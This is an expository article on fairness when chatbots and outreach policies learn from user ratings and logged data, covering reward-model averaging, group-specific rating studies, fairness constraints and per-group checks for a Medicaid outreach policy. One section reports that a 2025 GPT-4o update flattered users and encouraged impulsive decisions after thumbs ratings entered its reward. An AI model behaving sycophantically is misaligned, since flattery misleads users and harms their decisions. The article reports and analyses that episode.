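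Some people also find feedback harder to give. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies four barriers, including checking whether an answer is right and explaining what is wrong with it. A minority of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents reported obstacles to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, most commonly language and internet connections. People writing in a second language might therefore leave fewer comments, though neither study tested this.

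Written feedback has an advantage over hearts when people give it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that models fixed a problem more often when they could read the user's complaint about it. Other language models, acting as judges, often preferred the uncorrected answers. A company that used such judges to decide whether feedback was worth collecting could wrongly conclude that it wasn't.

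### Thumbs ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more public failure with user ratings. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and didn't publish a test isolating the ratings' effect.

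Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Its live tests relied on aggregate measures, such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The episode is good evidence that positive ratings can coincide with worse behaviour. OpenAI's account includes no results by demographic group, so it provides no evidence that the ratings favoured one group over another.

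In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of several. In the example above, members of group R could then choose a plain chatbot, but only if they knew about the setting. Among respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not given feedback, the most common reason was that they hadn't known they could.

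OpenAI also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when live tests looked good. It planned to let some users opt in to testing new versions early and comment on them directly. These comments should be more informative than a thumbs-up, but they will again come from people who chose to respond.

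## Ratings from different groups: what a reward model learns from each

Studies of how groups differ in their preferences mostly use solicited ratings, not engagement logs. Researchers recruit people and ask each to judge a fixed number of answers, so someone who would never press a heart in Meta AI supplies as much data as someone who presses it daily. If models trained on different groups' ratings still differ, the cause is what the groups prefer or how they use the rating scale, not how often they respond.

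For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers were all to questions about gender. They came from a model without safety filters, so that raters would see a wide range of objectionable text.

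### Equal numbers of ratings from each group

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% |
| Black people | White people | Sensitive | +58% |
| Black people | White people | Emotionally aware | +44% |
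| People aged 51 to 60 | People aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | −41% |

The paper's wording makes these differences sound larger than they are. The paper, which Ali and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, says that men rated answers "18% less toxic", but that figure is a reduction in odds. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. The abstract also gives 27.9% as the conservatives' difference in emotional awareness, while the main text gives 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. The differences are probably real, because seven of the 70 coefficients tested had a p-value of 0.01 or less, and fewer than one would be expected by chance.

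The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings, using separate copies for each group and the same number of ratings from each of the two groups they were comparing. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and white raters' models scored 4.7 points higher than Black raters' models. Women's ratings led to toxicity scores 3.4 points lower than men's. (The results section gives 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.)

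These gaps probably arose because the groups ranked some answers differently, or because one group ranked them less consistently. One group's habit of giving higher ratings overall can't explain the gaps by itself. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer, so a constant difference between the groups' ratings cancels out.

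It is also unclear which models each group would prefer. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but a model that GPT-4o-mini rates as more emotionally aware may not seem so to Black or conservative users. To find out, the researchers would need to have each group rate the finished models.

DPO has no separate reward model, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about what a reward model would learn. One experiment compared DPO with another method that doesn't train a reward model and instead converts ratings into rewards by a fixed rule. For example, rewards range from 1 for strongly disagreeing that an answer is toxic to 0 for strongly agreeing. That method reduced toxicity by 2 points, compared with 16 for DPO.

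### Rating scales and disagreement

How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | 0.158 |
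| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Using a majority vote instead of every rating caused an 8.4-point drop, more than twice the difference between men's and women's ratings. Changing the rating scale had a smaller effect. Ali and colleagues converted five-point ratings to shorter scales instead of asking people to use those scales, and the two-point version excluded every neutral rating, so it also had less data.

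Lack of data may also explain the last row, since raters disagreed about 85% of the answers and requiring full agreement left few examples to learn from. It explains the majority vote result less well. Majority voting and averaging both reduce about three ratings per answer to one label, yet averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating. An average takes into account how high or low the minority's ratings are, while a majority vote ignores them. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 5, 3 and 3, the majority vote is 3, but the average rounds to 4.

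Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. The result for averaging supports a narrower claim, because a minority's opinion can move the averaged label, but the average doesn't keep that opinion separate.

### How a shared reward model averages preferences

Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

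P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer A, 30% always prefer answer B, and nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of person is asking. The reward model fits the data best by predicting that a rater will choose A 70% of the time. It therefore sets r_A − r_B to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, as if everyone had the same mild preference for A.

Training the chatbot then exaggerates that preference. The training balances reward against a penalty, β, for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the new odds of A are e^(0.85/β) to 1:

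| Penalty β | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the 30% almost never get the answer they prefer. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, as Meta did with its hearts, has the same effect whenever those answers include both A and B.

As with the clinic's pooled messages, though, the larger group doesn't always determine the result. If the larger group chose A 60% of the time and the smaller group chose it 5% of the time, the average probability of choosing A would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5%, or 43.5%, and the reward model would favour B.

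Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on the error that this averaging causes:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here φ is the set of parameters of the shared reward model, and φ_u is the set that would fit group u. The group's share of the ratings is η_u, and D is a cap on the size of the model's features. The term ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups. With two groups, it ranges from 0 if they choose in the same way to 1 if they never agree. In the example ε is 1, so the guaranteed error is 0.7/4D for the minority and 0.3/4D for the majority.

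A second result describes how this error affects the chatbot. Group u gets less reward than it would from a chatbot trained for that group alone, and the difference is at least a constant times ε(1 − η_u). The proof sketch seems to lead to the square of that expression, so the exact formula may be wrong, but in either version the minimum loss is larger for a smaller or more unusual group. Both results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and they don't apply to a model that can tell from the prompt which group is asking.

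Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a shared reward model on choices by two groups of simulated users, played by GPT-4, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time the majority was twice the size of the minority, when the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The preferences of real groups may overlap more than those of simulated groups told to want different things.

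### When "group" means a field of study

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight leading reward models for what they call group fairness across eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field, they collected 2,000 papers from an online archive, turned each title into a request to write an abstract, and had the reward models score the real abstract as the response. They reasoned that a fair model should give every field the same average score, because experts wrote all the abstracts.

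In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, but some of these were not small. The published statistics imply that the field accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

These groups wrote the texts, not the questions put to a chatbot, and the study has no data on what economists or physicists prefer. Even if economists asked all the questions about economics, a lower average score for their field would not necessarily give them worse answers. The chatbot's training compares answers to the same prompt, so a fixed penalty on economics cancels, as it did for the clinic's messages. The penalty would matter if a company compared average scores across fields to decide where its chatbot needed work.

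Song and colleagues also report that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure of fairness is unreliable because rewards, like Meta AI's helpfulness scores, have no fixed zero. They divided the largest gap between fields by the model's average reward, which gave results from 10% to 263%. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward changes no ranking but shrinks the gap to 9%. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B, had a gap of only 12% on this measure, but its differences between fields were the second largest of the eight models on a test that such shifts don't affect.

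### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with demographic groups, using 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the percentage of each group that gave each answer.

The overall match depended mostly on the model. On another data set, PRISM, which contains people's conversations with chatbots and their feedback, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. But different models tended to match the same groups best. In the opinion surveys, their rankings of groups by closeness of match had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) and near zero for US citizenship (0.05). The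 best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

A reward model may also resemble a group because of how widely its scores are spaced. Converting scores to percentages turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 73% and 27%, but rewards of 0.1 and 0 into 52% and 48%, although the ranking is the same. A model with closely spaced scores will therefore look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group's views.

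Users may also not want a chatbot to repeat their own opinions. Someone who thinks immigration should fall might still prefer a balanced account of the evidence, and the surveys didn't measure that preference.

Elle then tried telling the models whom to represent, for instance by adding "I was born as a female" before a question. This barely changed the scores, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. Elle ran these models in 2024 with one main prompt format, so newer reward models may respond differently. But a company can't assume that describing the user to its reward model will stop the averaging.

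### Fairness constraints during reward training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change the reward model's training instead. Like the cap on the gap in pickup rates at the pharmacy, their method puts an adjustable price on unequal treatment, but it applies the price to the reward model and not to the policy. In its simplest form, called demographic parity, the constraint is:

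|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ

Here qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answers that people in group i preferred, and γᵢ is the largest allowed difference between qᵢ and q₁, the average for the reference group. With ten groups, comparing each of the others to the reference takes nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. If every group is within 3 points of the reference, no two groups can be more than 6 points apart.

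In the example of answers A and B, where preferences conflict, a reward model trained without a constraint gives a probability of 0.7 to A, the majority's choice, and 0.3 to B, a gap of 0.4. Limiting the gap to 0.2 moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. But with a penalty β of 0.1, the chatbot would still give A to 98.3% of users, compared with 99.98% without the limit. Only a limit of zero would restore an even split, and the reward model would then score both answers equally.

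Choi and colleagues prove that a chatbot trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The example is consistent with that guarantee, which does not establish how much fairer the chatbot will be. Part of the error depends on the size of the smallest group, so the guarantee is weakest where data are scarce.

The reward models were trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions are deliberately ambiguous, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. One example is who planted a bomb, when the text mentions only that a Christian and a Muslim ran away. The table shows bias scores on the ambiguous questions, where lower is better. Equalised odds compares groups separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. Counterfactual fairness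 compares people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never dropped by more than 2 points. The comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the PRISM data. The type of constraint seems to matter, at least for Gemma. In a separate test on employment records, which did include an unconstrained model, demographic parity reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7 without reducing accuracy.

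The meaning of "group" also changes between training and testing. PRISM's groups are the people who gave the feedback, while BBQ's are the people in the questions. A reward model could predict Muslim and Christian raters' choices equally well and still favor the answer that the Muslim planted the bomb when there is no evidence for it. The BBQ results are valuable evidence of less stereotyping, but they don't show whether the constrained models serve different groups of users more equally.

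### One reward model or several

Training several reward models avoids averaging preferences across groups. Chakraborty and colleagues do this without collecting demographic data. Their method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats. In a test with two simulated groups, it assigned every user to the correct group within four rounds. The method then trains a single chatbot, at each step raising the reward of whichever group is worst off.

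The new method worked well when one answer could please both groups. In a test with film reviews, 80% of the raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. A chatbot trained on a shared reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with the new method wrote short, positive ones. In a larger test, where the majority was ten times the size of the minority, the shared-reward chatbot beat the original model 45% of the time by the minority's standards. The new method raised this to 60% with no loss for the majority. The test used only 50 prompts, but two other pairs of groups showed gains of about 10 points.

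When the groups want opposite things, helping the worst-off group has a cost. If everyone in the 70% example cares equally about the answer, these are the shares of people who get the one they prefer:

| Approach | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, shared reward, weak penalty | about 100% | about 0% | 70% |
| One chatbot, worst-off group first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate chatbot for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

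Finding the worst-off group is also hard because, in a Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave its preferences unchanged but could make the other group look worse off. The method therefore needs a common scale, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

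Training a separate chatbot for each group could help, since *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training against a single reward tends to make a model's outputs more uniform. But demographic groups are rarely as united as those in the last row of the table. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer A, and everyone else prefers B. A shared chatbot would satisfy half of all users, separate chatbots for the two groups would satisfy 60%, and letting each person choose would satisfy everyone.

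Separate models also have less data to learn from. The study had only 138 Black participants, who gave 690 ratings of each quality. A reward model for each individual would have far less, especially if it relied on signals as rare as hearts. Grouping people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise, though real users will be harder to sort than simulated ones. For simple matters such as warmth or length, a company could ask users what they prefer.

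Personal preferences are a poor basis for judging toxicity, because the person who reads an insult is often not its target. Men in Ali and colleagues' study rated answers about gender as less toxic than women did. Training a reward model only on men's ratings might produce a chatbot that men liked better, but that chatbot could also be more likely to insult women. There is a good case for a shared standard for toxicity, even if users can choose the tone. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's ratings, and whether the people an answer describes should count for more than the person who asked.

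## Medicaid outreach: checking a policy by group before launch

A health programme has to rely mostly on its log to check a new policy, whereas a company can ask people from each group to rate a new chatbot before releasing it.

Waymark, a US company, helps people on Medicaid with medical appointments, benefits and social services. Its staff decide each week whom to contact, how and how often. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, trained a policy on records of these decisions and examined its results by age, sex, race and other characteristics.

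The reward in this study is negative when a patient has an adverse event, such as an unplanned emergency visit or hospital admission, and zero otherwise. For a patient who stays well, the reward is the same whether they answer the calls or ignore them all. This reward measures benefit better than clicks do, but the operator needs to make the same checks with either.

### A policy close to the old one

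*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same programme, describes a log of 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. Each decision is one of nine actions, including phone calls, home visits and taking no action.

The system trains a risk model to estimate the chance of an adverse event from the patient's situation. It treats decisions with an estimated risk above a threshold as unsafe and drops them from the training data. It then trains a second model to predict which action staff chose in the remaining cases, and uses that model as the policy.

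In the companion paper, which used one threshold for everyone, adverse events followed 1.82% of all decisions and 1.15% of the "safe" ones. The paper calls this a relative reduction of 36.8%, but the difference comes from setting aside the riskiest 12% of decisions, about 6.7% of which were followed by adverse events. The filter didn't prevent any adverse events. The risk model also doesn't include the action staff took, so it can't be used to estimate whether a home visit would have kept someone out of hospital. The patients it marks as unsafe may be the ones who most need a visit.

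The fairness method gives each group its own threshold, using one of two rules. Equal coverage aims to count 90% of each group's decisions as safe. The harm cap sets each group's threshold as high as possible while keeping the harm rate among its safe decisions within a margin, ε, of the rate under a single threshold. These were the results by race:

| Rule | Decisions counted as safe | Harm rate among them |
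|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 87.5–88.1% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Harm cap | 99.6–99.7% | 1.6–1.8% |

The harm cap had almost no effect because ε was 2 percentage points. Adding that to a rate of about 1.1% allows a harm rate of about 3.1%, well above the 1.82% with no filter.

Equal coverage worked as designed, but it can filter high-risk decisions unevenly when groups differ in risk. Suppose 5% of one group's decisions and 20% of another's are high-risk. Dropping the riskiest tenth of each group's decisions would remove some ordinary decisions from the first group and leave half of the high-risk ones in the second.

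Neither rule changed the policy's estimated value much. With equal coverage it was −0.165941, compared with −0.165938 for a policy trained on all the data to copy staff. Basu and colleagues attribute such near-ties to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation model. The policies also seem almost the same. In the published coefficients, a typical difference between patients changes the relative odds of two actions by less than 1%. In the companion paper, the copying model predicted the staff's action correctly 11.1% of the time, the same as random guessing among nine actions.

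Basu and colleagues also tried a neural method, whose estimated values ranged from −4.3 to 4.2. Six of the nine estimates were positive, which should be impossible if the reward never exceeds zero. They treat these figures only as a sensitivity check.

There is thus little sign that this policy would help or harm any group compared with current practice. For a policy that changed more, an operator could make five checks before launch:

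1. Compare response rates and missing records across groups.
2. Count how often the log contains the new policy's actions in each group.
3. Estimate the new policy's value for each group, with a margin of error.
4. Compare the reward model's predictions with recorded outcomes in each group.
5. Run a small randomised trial, or a simulation if a trial isn't possible.

### Missing records and missing labels

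The companion paper's log already contains differences between racial groups. If each adverse event counts as −1, there were about 15 events per 100 patient records for Black patients, 18 for white patients, 20 for Asian patients, 21 for Hispanic patients and 22 for people labelled "Other". The new policy didn't cause these differences, which could come from differences in health, in care or in how completely the log captures hospital visits.

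The race category "Other" has the worst outcomes and is the largest group, with 35% of the records. The programme can't do much with that finding until it knows who these people are. The race counts add up to 266,465, while the counts for sex add up to 168,126, the number of patients. The race table may count sequences of care instead of people, but an auditor should confirm what it counts before comparing groups.

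The researchers counted patients of unknown sex as male, which could create or hide a gap between men and women. Men's average reward was −0.195, compared with −0.184 for women. If 20,000 of the 72,294 patients counted as men had no recorded sex and averaged −0.21, the remaining men would average −0.189, and more than half of the gap would disappear. Reporting people with missing labels separately is safer, followed by testing how much the results change if they all belong to one group or the other.

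Operators can estimate missing demographic labels, as Meta does for race, but errors in the estimates can make a real gap look smaller. Other methods protect badly served subgroups without identifying them. According to Wang and colleagues, whose five-user simulation appeared earlier, these methods can protect minorities but haven't clearly improved results for users as a whole. Operators who use them also can't tell which group needed protection.

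Records can also go missing because people leave. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, studied four sets of tutoring records and warned that students who stay for many exercises may be more able or motivated than those who leave. They didn't compare demographic groups, but retention is easy to compare by group. If 80% of white patients and 60% of Hispanic patients remain in a log after six months, the later entries cover a more selective subset of Hispanic patients than of white patients.

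### Trials of each action

The second check concerns overlap, which does not require fully random decisions. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that such decisions are often unacceptable, since no court would release defendants by tossing a coin.

The operator should count the trials of each action within each group. Nine actions and five racial groups make 45 combinations, and splitting each by sex makes 90. An action may be common in the log as a whole but almost absent for older Asian men.

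Waymark's log doesn't record the propensities, so Basu and colleagues had to estimate them. Girard and colleagues faced the same problem and fitted a separate model of past choices for each round of exercises. They compared several off-policy estimators and treated agreement between them as a sign of reliability. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because estimators that use the same wrong propensities can all give the same wrong answer.

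### How large a harm the log can reveal

Suppose a new policy would always take an action that the logging policy chose with a propensity of 0.05, and 10% of people respond to it. Each response then has a weight of 20 in the inverse-propensity estimate. The standard deviation of a weighted entry is

√(0.10/0.05 − 0.10²) = 1.41

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 1.41/√n, where n is the number of records in the group.

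| Records in the group | Expected trials of the action | Expected responses | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | about 9 points |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | about 2 points |

With 1,000 records, the estimate would typically be 10%, give or take 9 points. If the group's response rate under the old policy was 14%, a drop to 10% under the new policy would mean losing more than a quarter of the group's responses. A standard test would detect that drop only about one time in seven with 1,000 records, but almost always with 20,000.

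A better reward model wouldn't reduce the margin of error much. Even if the doubly robust estimator started from the correct rate of 10% for everyone in the group, the margin would still be about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 trials. Features that predicted who would respond could reduce the margin further.

Basu and colleagues estimated the policy's value by race from just 2,000 sequences of care:

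| Group | Sequences | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |

The intervals for Asian and Hispanic patients are about three times as wide as the one for white patients. The policy's true value for Asian patients could be a third worse than the estimate and still be inside the interval. The companion paper lists 12,843 records for Asian patients, so evaluating the policy on the whole log could have made their interval about a tenth as wide.

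Basu and colleagues say the estimates overlap across groups, but the intervals for "Other" and white patients don't overlap. They also compared the policy with a reweighted version and got p-values between 0.95 and 0.99 in every group. A high p-value doesn't prove that two policies are equally good for a group, especially one with 99 sequences.

The group-specific safety thresholds have a similar problem. With 95% confidence, the share of a group's decisions that falls below its threshold could be lower than intended by as much as

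√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

This is about 1 percentage point with 20,000 records and nearly 10 points with 200. The system uses the overall threshold for groups with fewer than 200 records, which avoids erratic thresholds but leaves the smallest groups without the adjustment.

### RobinHood's high-confidence test

An operator who sees a wide interval still has to decide whether to launch. RobinHood, the rival method in the pharmacy study, applies a fixed rule. It chooses a candidate policy using one part of the log, tests it on the rest, and returns it only if the upper bound on the gap is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

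If RobinHood's assumptions hold, the chance that it returns a policy that breaks the limit is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose two groups have response rates near 10%, the estimated gap is 2 points and the limit is 5. To pass, the combined margin for the two groups must be below 3 points. With 95% confidence, the test would need roughly this many records from each group:

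| How often the log contains the new policy's action | Using a t-test | Using Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2,000 | 9,700 |
| With a propensity of 0.05 | 44,000 | 3.9 million |

RobinHood can use either the t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test needs fewer records because it assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the entries are independent and lie within a known range, here 0 to 20 after weighting.

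While searching for a candidate, RobinHood also doubles the margin predicted for the final test, which favours cautious choices. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* describes this method as hard to apply to large, complex data sets.

When RobinHood finds no solution, there may be too little data to prove that a fair policy is fair. The operator would probably keep the old policy, which never had to pass the test and could have a wider gap than the rejected one, so it would be sensible to test both.

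### Calibration and false zeros

The fourth check is whether the reward or risk model is calibrated for each group. If the risk model assigns a 3% risk to many decisions about Hispanic patients, adverse events should follow about 3% of them. The companion paper plots predicted and observed harm in ten bands of risk for each age, sex and racial group. Such plots also need large samples. In a band of 1,000 decisions with a harm rate of 1.82%, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the model could be off by two fifths undetected.

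Calibration on the whole log can also be misleading if the new policy prefers actions that are rare in the log. For older patients, a reward model may predict the results of phone calls well but those of home visits poorly. The operator should therefore repeat the check on the entries where the logged action matches the new policy's choice.

A harder problem is that the inputs may be wrong for some groups. US government records often contain medical claims for people on public insurance but not for those with private insurance. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) explain that a zero in these records may mean that a person had no treatment or that a private insurer paid for it. Standard methods for missing data don't work well here because they rely on missing entries being marked as missing. A Medicaid programme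 could have the same problem with new members who previously had private insurance.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size and have the same needs. In each group, half the people had no emergency visits last year and now have a 1% risk of an adverse event, while the other half had four visits and have a 5% risk. The log is complete for group A but wrongly shows zero visits for half of group B's frequent visitors. If the programme contacts everyone with recorded visits, it will reach half of group A but only a quarter of group B.

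A model trained on these records would predict a risk of 1.8% for everyone with a zero. Their true risk is 1% in group A and 2.3% in group B, so a calibration check by group would reveal the error. But suppose the log also misses half of group B's adverse events. The model would then predict 1.1% for everyone with a zero, and the recorded rates would be 1.0% in group A and 1.2% in group B. The model would look well calibrated for both groups, although the true risk in group B is about twice the prediction.

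Akpinar and colleagues found that under-reporting could reduce disparities in theory but usually increased them in real data. They mainly considered systems such as child welfare screening, where selection is a burden and complete records can expose poor families to more scrutiny. In outreach, selection is a benefit, so incomplete records put people at a disadvantage.

Learning the correct relationship between past care and risk isn't enough to fix this, because the model will still receive false zeros when it makes predictions. In some experiments, the true coefficients led to less fair results than coefficients estimated from the flawed data. Akpinar and colleagues' methods for handling under-reporting had some success in reducing the disparities.

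### Low benefit or poor measurement

Suppose a call leads to a recorded response from 20% of group P and 10% of group Q. Calls may help group Q half as often, or the log may miss half of group Q's responses, as in the invented clinic. Even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish these explanations if it recorded responses in the same way.

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, resolve it by assuming that the groups are truly equal. In their model,

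recorded reward = β · x + ψ · x + noise

Here x is a list of features, β · x is the true reward, and ψ · x is the distortion from social or measurement bias, which is zero for the unaffected group. If the average true reward is the same in both groups, any difference in the recorded averages must come from ψ. The algorithm estimates this difference and corrects for it. In the example, it would add 10 points to the estimates for group Q.

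With 100 calls, dividing them evenly would help 15 people if the assumption of equality is wrong, compared with 20 if they all went to group P. If the assumption is right, any division would help 20 people, but a programme that trusted the log would give group Q no calls. Assuming equality would therefore lose at most a quarter of the benefit, and some programmes might accept that risk to avoid excluding a group by mistake.

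In simulations with bias they had added, Schumann and colleagues found that the algorithm chose the affected group's options in proportion to their number and lost less true reward than the alternatives. They also tested it on household incomes in the Philippines, where households headed by women often earn more. The algorithm treated the lower incomes of households headed by men as the result of bias and chose the two kinds of household about equally often. But the researchers attribute the income difference mostly to women working abroad, which suggests that it is real. They acknowledge that they can't calculate how much true reward the algorithm loses on real data.

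Outside evidence is a better basis for a correction. For each group, the programme could take 100 people whose clinic records show that they kept an appointment after a call, then count how many the log marks as having responded. If the log misses half of group Q's responses, the count should be 50, give or take 10.

### Fair decisions from week to week

Biased measurements can do more damage when one week's record affects the next week's care. In a hypothetical programme, counsellors call patients who rate their pain at 6 or more out of 10. If women report lower scores than men for the same pain, they will get fewer calls. With less help, some may get worse, and their later records will reflect both their reluctance to report pain and the care they missed.

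Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, address this problem with data from 207 patients in a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. They call a decision counterfactually fair if the patient would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. The comparison changes everything that follows from group membership, including earlier scores, but keeps the patient's individual circumstances the same. Deleting gender from the records wouldn't make decisions fair in this sense, because the pain scores would still differ by gender.

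The method estimates what each patient's records would have looked like if the patient had belonged to the other group. Suppose that, after the same previous score and treatment, women report an average pain of 4 and men an average of 6. A woman who reports 5 is one point above the women's average, so her estimated score as a man is 7. The policy receives both scores. A man who reports 7 gets the same pair, so the policy treats the two patients alike. The next week's estimate starts from both versions of the previous score, so the earlier difference doesn't re-enter through the patient's history.

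Wang and colleagues report that this greatly improved fair access to counselling. But nobody can observe the same patient as both a woman and a man, so any measure of counterfactual fairness also relies on a model. With at most 2,484 patient-weeks of data, that model can't be very detailed.

The method also assumes that a patient's individual part of the score, the extra point in the example, would be the same in either group. This could be wrong if men's scores vary twice as much as women's, and the woman's score as a man should then perhaps be 8. One alternative is to match people by rank, so that a woman who scores higher than 80% of women gets the score that is higher than 80% of men's. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a preprocessing method that maps distributions this way.

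Even a perfect mapping can't show whether the women in the example under-report pain or have less of it. If they have less, the method will send some calls to women who need them less than the men who miss out. A counselling call may also help someone with a private room more than someone who shares one, so an operator would still need to compare outcomes by group.

### A small randomised trial

If the earlier checks find no serious problem, a trial can test what couldn't be tested with the logged data. Patients would receive either the new policy's actions or the usual ones, chosen at random with known probabilities. A simulation is cheaper, but it can make a policy look better than it is, as Meta found when it tested its housing adverts.

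But random assignment doesn't make the resulting policy fair. Engineers sometimes estimate the average response rate from a small trial and use it to correct a much larger biased log. Wang and colleagues, who wrote about the five-user simulation, show that this can fail for the least responsive group. If the average response rate is 20% but that group's rate is 10%, the correction is off by a factor of two for that group. Random data also wouldn't have stopped the policy in the invented clinic from giving every nurse call to younger patients.

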